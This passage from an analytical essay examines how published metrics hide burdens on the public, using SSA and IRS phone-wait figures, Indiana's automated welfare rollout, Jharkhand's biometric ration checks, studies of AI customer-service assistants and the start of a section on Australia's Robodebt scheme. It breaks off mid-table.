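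Another 3 million callers heard a message asking them to try again later. In March 2025, 29.4% of calls seeking an employee got this busy message. SSA has since reported a busy rate of zero, which spares callers from having to redial. However, the agency can eliminate the busy message by allowing more callers into the queue, even if it doesn't answer more calls. Its old phone system took about 12,000 calls across all queues before callers began to get the message. On the new system, the agency sets its own limits, and some single queues hold up to 40,000 calls.

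The calls that the automated system handled count as a success. It answers 74 common questions and can complete a few requests, such as sending a replacement Medicare card. From May to September 2025, callers spent an average of 2.6 minutes in the system, which is far better than an hour on hold for someone who needs a simple form.

Callers who speak to an SSA employee can answer a survey afterwards. In fiscal 2025, 87% of those who answered the relevant question said that the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. That figure excludes people who dealt only with the automated system, because they get no such survey. They can leave comments on the agency's website, but that form covers every kind of service, so SSA knows much less about whether their calls went well.

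The number of callers served by automation is also uncertain. Until April 2025 the Social Security Administration counted automated responses instead of calls, so one person who asked about a lost card and then about office hours could count twice. A table the agency sent to Congress in 2026 lists 24.7 million callers served by self-service in the seven months to April 2025, or 3.5 million a month. Subtracting these from the year's total of 34.7 million leaves about 2 million a month after the agency corrected its method. Some of the drop must be due to fewer calls, since calls had surged early in the year, but the 34.7 million is probably too high, and so is the 65% rise in callers served that both the agency and the auditors cite.

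Over the same five months, 3.8 million people hung up on the automated system before giving a response or completing a task, nearly four for every ten calls it handled. Some may have dialled the wrong number or found the answer elsewhere.

SSA also had no figure for the median, the wait that half of callers exceed. In the summer of 2025, its website listed an average speed of answer of 18.5 minutes for the year so far. According to Luhby, a chart just below that figure showed that fewer than half of calls were answered within two hours.

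The audit covered only the national number, but many people call their local office instead. According to the agency's table, local offices received 32.1 million calls between October 2025 and April 2026, about 40% of the combined total, and served 17.5 million callers. About 45% of calls to local offices therefore went unserved, compared with about 25% of calls to the national number.

### Whether the service improved

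In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, the Social Security Administration (SSA) stressed the auditors' conclusion that its published telephone figures were accurate and that service had improved. The auditors had recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data. This showed that SSA had applied its definition correctly, but not whether the definition was a good one. The audit report also explains that counting callbacks as zero reduces the average.

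Social Security Commissioner Frank Bisignano told a House committee in June 2026 that the agency measures its phone service "the same way every industry does" (quoted in Office of Rep. Larson, *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics*, 2026). Luhby notes that the Biden administration also published the average speed of answer. The measure and its weakness are therefore not new, but the measure became more misleading once most callers who reached an employee did so through callbacks.

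Waits fell during 2025 whichever definition is used. Between January and September, the published average fell from 30 minutes to 7, the time on hold from 100 minutes to 19, and the wait for a callback from 152 minutes to 62. If callback time is counted in full and the share of callbacks is assumed to be constant, the average fell from about 139 minutes to about 52, a smaller proportional drop than the published one but still a large one. Between June and July, the published figure fell by 44% while the time on hold fell by about two-thirds, so the published figure understated part of the gain.

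Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. The average speed of answer peaked at 42 minutes in November 2023 and fell to 12 by September 2024, before fiscal 2025 began. SSA moved to its new phone system in August 2024. Max Richtman, head of the advocacy group National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, testified to Congress that the agency introduced the present callback option in 2024, though he is otherwise sharply critical of the agency (Richtman 2026). A callback option can lower the average on its own. If everyone holds for 59 minutes and 72% of them then switch to callbacks, the average drops to 17 minutes even if nobody gets help any sooner. The auditors did not check the data for fiscal 2024, so it is unknown how much of the fall came from callbacks.

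The size of the improvement also depends on the agency's choice of starting point. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives an average of 27.6 minutes for fiscal 2024. An August release from the Social Security Administration (2026) instead compares the July 2026 average of 0.6 minutes with 34 minutes "in fiscal year 2024", a reduction of 98%. The agency's table for Congress shows that the 34-minute average covers only the first seven months of that year, which included the worst of the waits. Comparing whole years gives a smaller but still large reduction. SSA reported an average of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, almost 80% below fiscal 2024, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

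Other figures for 2026 also indicate that more people were getting through to an employee. In the seven months to April, the agency's employees served 22.9 million callers on the national number, 31% more than a year earlier. The share of calls that the agency reports as answered rose from 48% to 75%.

It is harder to say how long they waited for a callback. SSA published hold and callback times in the spring of 2025 and removed them that summer. Agency staff told the auditors that changes to the website reflected what SSA's leaders, of whom there were five in one year, thought was most important to the public. Bisignano told lawmakers that he did not want to discourage people from calling. His concern has some merit, since a person who sees a two-hour wait might put off a call she needs to make. But she might also choose a quieter time of day, which would shorten the wait for her and for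 others in the queue.

In March 2026 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a left-leaning think tank, complained that SSA still did not share hold and callback times. According to Richtman, that remained true in June, and the latest callback figure was the one for September 2025 that the auditors had obtained. The agency's table for Congress omits both times, as does Newsroom America's account of the October results. There is no sign that SSA had resumed publishing them through October 2026.

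When Representative Judy Chu asked about callbacks at the June hearing, Bisignano confirmed that the agency counts them as waits of zero and said that they generally take less than 30 minutes, according to 401k Specialist's *Social Security's Bisignano Reports 'Record Low' Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. If he is right and callbacks still make up about 72% of the calls that employees handle, counting their full waits would raise the fiscal 2026 average from 5.6 minutes to at most about 27, which would still be a great improvement on 95. In a month when the average is 0.6 minutes, the agency may seldom need to offer callbacks, because the expected wait will rarely exceed five minutes. But the average alone is not enough to confirm this, since callbacks accepted at busy times of day would count as zero.

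The agency's estimates of the time it has saved the public are even harder to assess. The Social Security Administration (2026) estimated nearly 40 million hours in June 2026 and nearly 50 million in August, but neither release includes the calculation. Newsroom America reports that in October the agency claimed to have saved 200 million hours in fiscal 2025 alone. Callers to the national number spent about 43 million hours that year waiting for callbacks and about 9 million on hold before getting through, so the largest estimate must include much more than telephone waits.

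### The cost of moving staff to the phones

In July 2025 SSA began assigning about 1,000 local office employees a day to the national number, and the average speed of answer, a measure of waiting time, fell by almost half within a month. Employees do none of their usual work on the days they are assigned to the number. The auditors did not examine how this affected local offices. Managers told the auditors they had been monitoring waits at those offices and had found no major problems.

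Critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) argue that temporary reassignments like this shift bottlenecks elsewhere. Union official Edwin Osorio told Luhby that in 36 offices in and around New York City, most customer service representatives were answering the national number. The specialists who normally process claims had to replace lost cards and change addresses instead. The agency replied that it had moved fewer than 5% of local office staff and that service there was much the same.

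The national figures only partly support the critics. In the seven months to April 2026, local office employees served 11.8 million callers, 20% fewer than in the same months two years earlier, while automated systems at those offices served 5.7 million, up from none. But visitors waited 30% less, and the number of new disability claims awaiting a decision fell by almost a third. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities points out that the number of disability appeals awaiting a hearing rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, though the agency's table shows that the average time to process a hearing fell by about three months over two years. Some offices may also have serious problems that national figures don't show. Richtman describes one in Medford, Massachusetts, where a single employee was serving a full waiting room while at least 70 people queued outside.

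A quick answer also does little good if the person who picks up cannot help. Representative Don Beyer said at the hearing that reassigned employees were reportedly getting three hours of training, when such staff once got months. The president of the employees' union wrote that managers were telling staff to finish calls within five or six minutes, which she believed led people to call again. *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a survey of people who represent claimants, includes a respondent from Burlington, Vermont, who said that waits might be getting shorter but that callers were not getting help once they got through. All of these people have an interest in the dispute, and a survey of advocates attracts those with complaints. Their claim is still plausible, and the average speed of answer could not reveal the problem because it counts a repeat call as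 another promptly answered call.

### What the tax service counts

The IRS publishes an average phone wait and a percentage called the level of service, which is supposed to measure how often taxpayers who ask for an employee reach one. For the 2024 filing season, from January to mid-April, it reported a level of service of 88% and an average wait of 3 minutes, compared with 15% and 28 minutes in 2022. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025) examined which calls these figures covered.

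They covered 33 of the IRS's 60 staffed telephone lines. The IRS calls these its main lines. They take general questions about tax returns and refunds, and accounted for about two-thirds of the calls that IRS employees answered. Across all 60 lines, the level of service in the filing season was 63%, and wait times differed even more than service levels did.

| Lines | Average wait, 2024 filing season | Average wait, fiscal 2024 |
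|---|---|---|
| 33 main lines | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Compliance lines | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Other units' lines | 17 minutes | 16 minutes |
| All 60 staffed lines | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |

The published figures omit some phone lines, including those for people who owe the IRS money, victims of identity theft, and spouses who say they should not be liable for a partner's tax. These callers usually have a more complicated problem than someone asking when her refund will arrive, and often more to lose. Including them in a single average would still hide how long they wait. The overall average of 8 minutes combines two-thirds of callers who wait 3 minutes with one-third who wait about 18, so it describes hardly anyone's wait in either group.

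The choice of season has a similar effect. For all of fiscal 2024, the level of service on the main lines was 65%. It reached 92% in January and fell to 48% in June, when the average wait on those lines was 13 minutes. The IRS moves employees from other work to the phones for the filing season, and in 2023 and 2024 the Treasury Secretary set a goal of 85% specifically for that season. It is sensible to staff the phones most heavily when most people call, but taxpayers who receive a letter in May about a mistake in their return call after the period the goal covers.

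The IRS also measures a single caller's waits separately. When an employee transfers someone to another queue, the IRS treats the transfer as a new service and restarts the wait time. It does not report any caller's total time in queues. Suppose a taxpayer waits 3 minutes on a main line, explains her problem, and then waits 19 minutes on a compliance line. She has waited 22 minutes, but the published average includes only the first 3 because it excludes the compliance line. An average over all 60 lines would include both waits, with a mean of 11 minutes. In fiscal 2024, employees transferred about 33% of calls to a colleague without having resolved them. Some transfers are necessary, for example when a caller needs an interpreter.

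The evidence behind this audit is somewhat weaker than in the SSA case. The tax auditors had no access to the original telephone records and relied on IRS reports, so they rated the data as of "undetermined reliability". However, they could also use test calls made by their own office. In tests published in November 2023, callers to 21 lines spent more than 30 minutes on hold and hung up without reaching anyone. In a second round, published in February 2025, callers waited 30 minutes or more on 18 lines, including six from the first round. These tests are too few to give a reliable average, but they measure the wait from the caller's end and do not depend on the agency's definitions.

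### Voicebots and the level of service

The IRS has added voicebots, which talk with callers and answer some of their questions, to reduce the number of people trying to reach an employee. This can shorten the wait for everyone. The level of service measures only whether callers who ask for an employee get one, so it cannot show whether any shorter wait comes from solving people's problems.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people call to speak to an employee, and employees answer 60 of them, for a level of service of 60%. The agency then installs a voicebot, and 25 of the calls end before the caller asks for a person. Employees still answer 60 calls, but now out of 75, so the level of service rises to 80%. The increase is the same whether the bot helped all 25 callers or they all hung up in frustration.

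SSA counts automated calls as callers served, so its count can include people the bot failed to help. The IRS excludes automated calls from its level of service, so that measure doesn't reflect its bot's failures. To find these failures, either agency would have to ask people who dealt only with the bot whether they got what they called for.

### The IRS's objections

The inspector general recommended that the IRS publish throughout the year the level of service both for its main lines and for all staffed lines, along with average waits for every line that offers live help. The IRS rejected both recommendations. It argued that most people call the main helpline, that wait times for more than a hundred lines would confuse the public, and that keeping them up to date would unduly burden the agency. It also said that it gives filing-season wait times so that taxpayers can decide when to call.

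The first argument has some force, because a taxpayer is more likely to use one clear figure than a long table. But the IRS could add a single figure for all staffed lines, which its managers already monitor throughout the year, and this should take little extra work. A figure for the filing season doesn't help someone decide whether to call in May or August.

The IRS also objected that the level of service does not show what taxpayers experience when they call. The auditors replied that reaching an employee is part of that experience. The agency publicises the figure as evidence of better service, which is hard to reconcile with its objection. The objection is also close to the critics' view. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, had called the figure "materially misleading" in 2024 and argued that it leads the agency to put resources in the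 wrong places.

The IRS has limited freedom to drop the measure, because the Treasury and the White House budget office decide which figures go into its budget documents, but it can publish others. At the time of the audit, it was developing a measure similar to first contact resolution, the share of people whose problem is solved the first time they get in touch, and planned to begin collecting data during fiscal 2025. A transferred call would no longer count as two quick answers under such a measure. If the measure were based on employees' calls, however, it would still leave out people who spoke only to a bot.

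Pressure on phone service has since grown. Bisignano, who now also runs the IRS, told senators in April 2026 that the IRS had just had its most successful filing season ever. The IRS had lost 27% of its workforce the previous year, missed its hiring goals and, like SSA, temporarily moved many employees to work with the public.

### How much automation had to do with it

Both audits show that published figures left out time that callers spent, but not that automation added to that time. Within a year at SSA, a new law affecting more than 3.2 million beneficiaries set off a surge of calls, the agency replaced its phone system and expanded the bot, and its telephone staff shrank from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 before the reassignments began.

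The monthly figures are only weak evidence of which change mattered most. Between June and July 2025, the number of employees available for the phones rose by about a quarter, the number of callers served rose slightly, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5, which suggests that staffing mattered most. But between January and June, the average had already fallen from 29.7 minutes to 13.3 while staff numbers were also falling. Fewer people were calling by then, and the bot may have helped by answering simple questions. At the IRS, the level of service rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 as the agency hired about 5,000 people to answer phones, so voicebots cannot explain all of the change there either.

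To find out whether a bot moved work onto callers, researchers would need to know what the callers did afterward. One person might get the address of her local office from the bot in two minutes and need nothing more. Another might hear an irrelevant answer, call twice more and take a morning off work to visit the office. In SSA's records, the first person would appear as one caller served, and the second might appear as three. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by comparing similar people who reached either a bot or an employee, and following them until their problem was solved.

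## Experiments on automated welfare offices and AI customer service

In 2007 and 2008, Indiana moved welfare cases in 59 of its 92 counties from local caseworkers to a remote system run by IBM, then stopped. This unintentionally created something close to an experiment. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares those counties with the rest to estimate how many people lost benefits because of the change. The data cover each person's benefits for years, but not the calls and letters during that time.

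### How Indiana replaced its caseworkers

Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's old system "America's worst welfare system". *Postmortem on a Public Sector Contract Collapse* (Heinrich and Malatesta, 2022) reports that 48% of clients said it was difficult to reach a caseworker, and that the state put the error rate in decisions about long-term nursing home care at about 35%. In December 2006, the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, which led a group of companies that would process applications and renewals for federal food stamps, Medicaid, and cash aid for poor families with children. State officials kept the final say on who qualified.

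Until then, each caseworker had a list of families and guided them through the process in person. Under the new system, people applied online or by phone, and a computer queued each task for whichever worker was free, so callers spoke to someone different each time. The automation consisted largely of scanning, routing and standard procedures. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to the contractor's call centres, so people still did much of the processing.

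Applicants took on much of the remaining work. IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so people had to resubmit documents that their local office held only on paper. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009, and a single missing document could lead to a denial. In its later lawsuit against IBM, the state described a woman who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She lost her benefits even though she told the call centre why she had missed it.

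Refusal letters added a learning cost. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the agency first sent each applicant a form with ticks beside the kinds of proof it wanted. If anything was missing at the deadline, it sent a letter with a standard phrase such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", which did not name the missing document. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that won the case for the applicants, says the agency could ask for as many as 20 to 30 documents. Someone who had sent 25 had to work out which document was missing, perhaps by calling a phone line that nobody answered.

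The court ruled that the letters violated the constitutional right to due process, but that the state could refuse food aid to applicants who failed to cooperate. The court's account covers counties with in-person interviews and counties with telephone interviews, so the wording of the letters may not explain much of the difference between counties, though people with their own caseworkers at least had someone to ask.

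### The comparison between counties

The rollout reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. Together, these counties had 48% of the state's caseload. Wu and Meyer compared changes in these counties with changes in the others over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. They left out the two most populous counties, which include Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area, because neither resembled any of the automated ones.

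Comparing the automated counties with those that kept their caseworkers matters because the 2008 recession was pushing more people onto food aid everywhere. If enrolment rose by 20% in the counties that kept their caseworkers and by only 2% in the automated ones, an official looking only at the automated counties would see no harm. Yet those counties would have about 15% fewer people on food aid than if their enrolment had also grown by 20%.

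This reasoning holds only if enrolment in the two groups of counties would have moved in parallel without automation. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, but their enrolment had followed the same path as the others' for five years before the rollout, and unemployment moved similarly in both groups afterwards. The results changed little when counties hit by the 2008 floods were left out, or when counties across the border in neighbouring states were added. Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, showed almost no change. Enrolment in a federal benefit for elderly and disabled people with low incomes did fall by 2% to 3%, perhaps because caseworkers had been telling people about it.

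To see who lost benefits, Wu and Meyer linked the monthly records of nearly 3 million recipients to federal tax data. The benefit records show when each person joined and left a programme, and the tax data show what they earned before the change.

| | Cash aid | Food aid | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between renewals | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 months |
| New recipients still enrolled after a year | 30% | 52% | 76% |
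| Fall in enrolment one year after the rollout | 24% | 15% | 4% |
| Extra people leaving each month, per 1,000 recipients | 10.5 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| Remaining gap six years after the rollout | None | 3% | 2% |

Neither the increase in people leaving Medicaid nor the 3% gap in food aid after six years is statistically distinguishable from zero. The state also automated whole regions at a time, so there are fewer independent comparisons than counties. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the average falls in food aid and cash aid over three years were significant only at the weaker 10% level, and the fall in Medicaid was no longer significant.

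### Why renewals did the damage

New enrolments fell by a similar amount in all three programmes, with three to five fewer people joining each month for every 10,000 not already enrolled. The programmes differed mainly in how many people left. Families on cash aid had to renew every six months and report every change in income in between, and each time the system could lose a document or the family could make a mistake. Most people on Medicaid faced that risk once a year.

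Cash aid recipients were also poorer on average, so they might have been worse at coping with the paperwork. Wu and Meyer tested this by looking at people who were on all three programmes just before the rollout. Over the next three years, automation cut their enrolment in cash aid by 11.5% and in food aid by 4.2%, but left their enrolment in Medicaid almost unchanged. Since these were the same people, the difference suggests that the programmes' demands mattered, rather than the recipients' abilities. Those demands depend on more than how often recipients must renew. Hospitals and clinics have a financial reason to help uninsured patients enrol in Medicaid, but nobody has a similar reason to help with cash aid.

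Among families receiving cash aid, those with an adult on the claim were affected most. They had to meet work requirements and prove their earnings, and about 18 more of them per 1,000 left cash aid each month. Claims that covered only children, with little income to verify, were barely affected.

Cash aid nevertheless recovered completely, which Wu and Meyer attribute to turnover. Because of time limits, most families on cash aid in 2008 would have left it within a few years anyway, and new families enrolled under the repaired system. Medicaid has much slower turnover, which probably explains why its smaller loss lasted. Someone who failed to get onto Medicaid in 2008 might otherwise have stayed on it for years. As a rough check, if 76% of recipients stay on each year, a third are still enrolled after four years, so a 4% loss would shrink to a little over 1% even if nobody who missed out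 ever reapplied. The measured gap of 2% is not far from that, and people with lasting disabilities would stay longer than average.

### Who lost their benefits

The new burdens deterred people who were somewhat better off than those who still joined food aid, roughly as defenders of ordeals would hope. New recipients in the automated counties had 8.9% lower previous earnings and a 6.7% higher disability rate than new recipients would have had without the change.

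The pattern was reversed at renewal. People who left food aid in the automated counties had earned 7.9% less than leavers would have earned without automation, were more likely to be disabled, and had been on food aid longer. Normally, many people leave because they find work and no longer qualify, but in Indiana a larger share seem to have left because they could not get their paperwork processed.

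Wu and Meyer explain the two results by supposing that burdens deter both people who barely need the benefit and people who are least able to manage the process. First-time applicants include more of the first group. People up for renewal are disproportionately long-term recipients, and so include more of the second. This would also explain why earlier research on food aid seemed contradictory, with one study finding that burdens at application improved targeting and another that burdens at renewal worsened it.

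Among everyone still on food aid, average past income was 2.8% lower than it would otherwise have been, because the change in who joined outweighed the change in who left. An official who saw only this average could have concluded that the new system was directing aid to the neediest people, even though it was removing some of them from the programme.

Accuracy did improve somewhat. Overpayments of food aid fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, which suggests that some of the people who stayed away did not qualify. However, that comparison uses whole states, so it cannot separate the IBM counties from the others. Under Kleven and Kopczuk's model, losing some eligible people can be justified by a reduction in wrong payments. Wu and Meyer conclude that the system was probably not worthwhile even by that standard, because the people who lost aid at renewal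 were in greater need. Their evidence for cash aid and Medicaid points the same way but is noisier.

### What the contract rewarded

The contract addressed users in its policy objectives, which included accurate and timely decisions, better access and "decreasing inconvenience", as quoted in the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016). But another clause prevented these objectives from adding to IBM's obligations. Helping the state achieve them was one of eight general standards for judging IBM's work, and the specific financial penalties depended on a separate schedule of measures.

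Heinrich and Malatesta reviewed that schedule and found that almost all its measures were of process, such as office hours, the time taken to answer calls, time on hold, the resolution of scanned documents and the timeliness of procedures. The only measure of results for families was how many of them took part in work. IBM could lose money over long waits on hold, so some of the users' time did count. But the schedule, as Heinrich and Malatesta describe it, did not include the time people spent finding and resending documents that the contractor had mislaid, or the number of eligible people who gave up.

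The schedule included penalties and bonuses for accuracy, but they were to take effect only once the system was running in every county, which never happened. The parties agreed to apply some of the other performance indicators early, and IBM paid penalties for missing timeliness targets. While the system operated, IBM therefore lost money under the schedule for lateness but not for inaccuracy. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which paying a builder for punctuality draws his effort away from careful work.

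One account suggests that staff responded as the model predicts. Wu and Meyer cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who reports that call-centre workers who had fallen far behind sometimes recommended refusals early to make their performance look more timely. Such a refusal closed the case on time but left the applicant with the work of reapplying or appealing, either of which could take months. Nobody has established how often this happened.

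Yet the trial court found that IBM's timeliness figures were "consistently missing the mark", and the Supreme Court held that the company's failures together amounted to a serious breach of contract. Indiana therefore looks more like an overloaded service that failed on its own measures and left users with the extra burden than one that raised its score at its users' expense. The recession and the floods both increased demand, and the state kept adding work, including a new health insurance plan that drew far more applications than the state had forecast.

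The state initially judged the project much more favorably. In May 2008 the head of the welfare agency told legislators that it was "serving more people statewide and in a timelier manner" than ever, and in December the governor called the new system far better than the old one. The trial court also credited the project with substantial administrative savings and a large increase in the number of recipients in work. These claims could all have been true. With a recession driving up applications, the state could process more cases than before while a growing number of eligible people in the automated counties went without benefits.

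Indiana ended the contract in late 2009, moved decisions back to local offices and restored more in-person contact. A state statute reproduced by FindLaw calls for reports on wait times at local offices and on calls, the share of callers who hang up, and the contractor's performance figures.

Accounts of the project's failure need to be read with some care, because the state and IBM sued each other and each had reason to blame the other. Heinrich also gave expert evidence in the case. The county comparison doesn't depend on either side's account.

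### Fingerprint checks for food rations in India

Wu and Meyer measured lost benefits but not the time people spent keeping them. A family that kept its food aid after six calls and three trips to a scanner counts as unaffected in their data. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) recorded this burden directly through a randomized trial with the government of Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India.

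The trial concerned the Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme, which sells grain through ration shops at a small fraction of its market price. The price gap tempts shopkeepers to sell the grain on the open market instead. To stop them, the state gave each shop a machine that checks customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, the national identity database. To buy its rations, a household had to link at least one member's Aadhaar number to its ration card and send a linked member to the shop. If the scan failed three times, the person could ask for a one-time password by text message. Before the change, neighbours or friends often collected rations for someone who could not come.

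The researchers randomly chose 87 of 132 sub-districts to get the machines first and kept the other 45 as a comparison group. They surveyed a panel of about 3,800 households and matched the answers to government records of the grain sent to each shop. This let them measure leakage, the value of the grain that the government sent out but households never received. By early 2017, households in the first group reported that 91% of shops were using the machines, against 6% in the comparison group.

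On average, the fingerprint checks changed almost nothing that the government was likely to notice. The value of the rations that households received stayed about the same, as did leakage, which was 20% in the comparison group. Government spending on grain rose by about 2%. But the checks added 7 rupees, or 17%, to the cost of collecting a month's rations, which had been the equivalent of 41 rupees in time and fares per household. Trips on which a household came home with nothing doubled from 0.13 to 0.26 a month, or roughly one extra wasted trip every eight months.

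The machines cost the government 6.2 rupees per household per month. Recipients therefore bore about half the cost of the reform, and their share did not appear in any budget. This share is small compared with rations worth about 460 rupees a month, but the sample represents households with 15.1 million people.

A minority of households lost much more. The share that got no rations at all in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The result is clearer among the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card before the machines arrived. These households were poorer and less educated than others. Their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and the average value of their rations fell by 49 rupees a month. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that nearly 300,000 people lost access because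 of the checks.

### When savings include people turned away

The machines were meant to prepare for a second step, which began in July 2017. The state used their records to work out how much unsold grain each shop should still have, and sent it correspondingly less. Spending dropped immediately, with the value of the grain sent out falling by 19% in areas that had just received the machines and by 37% in areas that had used them for longer.

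Much of the government's saving was real, because shops had been diverting a good deal of grain. But for every 100 rupees the government saved in the first month, households received 22 rupees less in the newer areas and 34 rupees less in the older ones. The researchers estimate that an additional 1.7 million people got nothing that month. The policy was so unpopular that the state suspended it after four months. A government that counts only its spending would attribute the whole 100 rupees to reduced corruption. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that official claims about savings from Aadhaar had failed to separate reduced corruption from households' lost benefits.

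The evidence on the second step is weaker than the evidence from the trial of the fingerprint checks, because the second step started everywhere in the same month. The researchers had to compare the results with a projection of the earlier trend. As a rough check, they used goods that the policy did not cover, such as salt and sugar.

Much of the harm was avoidable. The state held shopkeepers responsible for grain that had gone missing months before the new rule began. When their deliveries shrank, shopkeepers passed part of the loss on to customers. The researchers estimate that forgiving the earlier shortfall could have cut leakage by 13.4% of the value sent out without reducing what households received. The state also gave shopkeepers no way to override the machine for households with no linked number.

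Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, introduced biometric cards for other welfare payments over several years and let officials override failed checks. An earlier study by the same researchers found that leakage fell there and that the process became easier for recipients. Because a similar technology had better results there, it is hard to attribute the exclusion in Jharkhand to fingerprint scanning itself.

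Face recognition has revived some of the same problems. In a commentary for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Tyagi describes children who lost food benefits because the software could not match their mother's face to her old photograph. These individual cases do not establish how often the matching fails.

### How far the welfare evidence applies to modern AI

Indiana's system sorted tasks and stored scans, and Jharkhand's compared fingerprints. Neither was anything like a current AI agent, which could read a document on arrival, tell the applicant at once that page two of her bank statement is missing, and answer every call. If Indiana's system had been able to do that, the state might have avoided most of the unanswered calls, much of the backlog, and refusals that gave no usable reason.

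The rules around the software could still do harm. If one missing paper ends a claim and nobody has the authority to make an exception, a faster system will end claims sooner. In both places, people with complicated cases suffered most when the person who used to make allowances for them was gone or lost the power to do so. An AI agent could have some of that discretion if the organisation decided to give it.

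Indiana also made several other changes within months: it took away personal caseworkers, required people to submit documents again, brought in new contractors and centralised decisions. The 15% fall in food aid is the combined effect of these changes and the software, which cannot be separated in the data. A state that installed the same system but kept its caseworkers might have lost far fewer people, or none. By 2016 every US state had online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for food aid, up from ten in 2002. Wu and Meyer note that earlier research on enrolment technology had mostly examined its benefits.

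### AI assistants and chatbots in customer service

Some of the best evidence that AI can help users comes from a service that kept its human staff. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents received the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

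Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved most in both speed and quality, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Customers were more polite to agents who had the assistant and asked for a manager less often. This is indirect evidence of a lower psychological cost, since customers usually ask for a manager when a conversation is going badly. Chats also became shorter, which saved time for both customers and agents.

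These measures leave out several burdens on customers. The number of problems resolved per hour does not include the wait before a chat begins, the time a customer has already spent trying to fix the problem, or a second contact a week later if the fix fails. Whether customers wait less depends on how the company uses the gain. If staff resolve 15% more problems per hour, the company can keep all its staff and shorten the queue, or handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer people and leave the queue as it was.

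Putting a chatbot in front of staff raises a different problem, because customers have to get past it to reach a person. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Hathaway and Dada (2025) ran online experiments in which participants chose between a chatbot that might fail and a direct line to a person, and were paid according to how they fared. Participants used the chatbot more when it performed better, but less than they would have if they had only wanted to minimise their expected time.

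Suppose the bot takes 2 minutes and solves 60% of problems, and the rest go to an employee for another 8 minutes. The bot route then takes 5.2 minutes on average. If the direct line takes 7 minutes, someone who cares only about average time should pick the bot, but many people prefer the direct line in choices of this kind. Kagan and colleagues call this "gatekeeper aversion," meaning that people dislike a first stage that may fail and send them to a second. A general distrust of algorithms can add to this aversion.

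This result may mean that people lose time by mistakenly avoiding the bot, in which case a company that steers them to it is helping them. Or they may be willing to spend a couple of extra minutes to avoid the uncertainty, a psychological burden that average handling time does not measure. The experiments give some support to the first explanation, because more people chose the bot when they knew how long it would take on average and what it could and could not do. But the participants had little at stake and were free to refuse the bot, unlike many callers to a benefits agency.

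## Inquiries and interviews on the work of proving and correcting

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received social security benefits. The system calculated many debts by a method that could not establish whether a person owed anything, and people then had to prove that they owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated the scheme and made 57 recommendations. Its overview chapter, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, draws on 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents.

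The Commission could therefore establish how the burden arose and what officials knew about it, which the comparison of Indiana's counties could not. Its findings do not show how often automated checks go wrong elsewhere.

### How averaging produced debts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the income recipients had declared with the yearly figures their employers had given the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole financial year.

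Suppose a student receives $500 a fortnight for half a year while she earns nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. In this simplified example, recipients can earn $200 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar they earn above that.

| Per fortnight, while she was claiming | Actual income | Averaged income |
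|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $100 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt of $5,200, and the scheme's 10% penalty brings it to $5,720. The student owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

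Robodebt used fixed rules and no machine learning, so anyone who knew the rules could have reproduced the student's false debt with a calculator. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the rules and reported that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the information available. The departments involved had misled his office about 2014 legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

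### Who had to find the evidence

The department had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but its own staff had investigated the differences.

| Task | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
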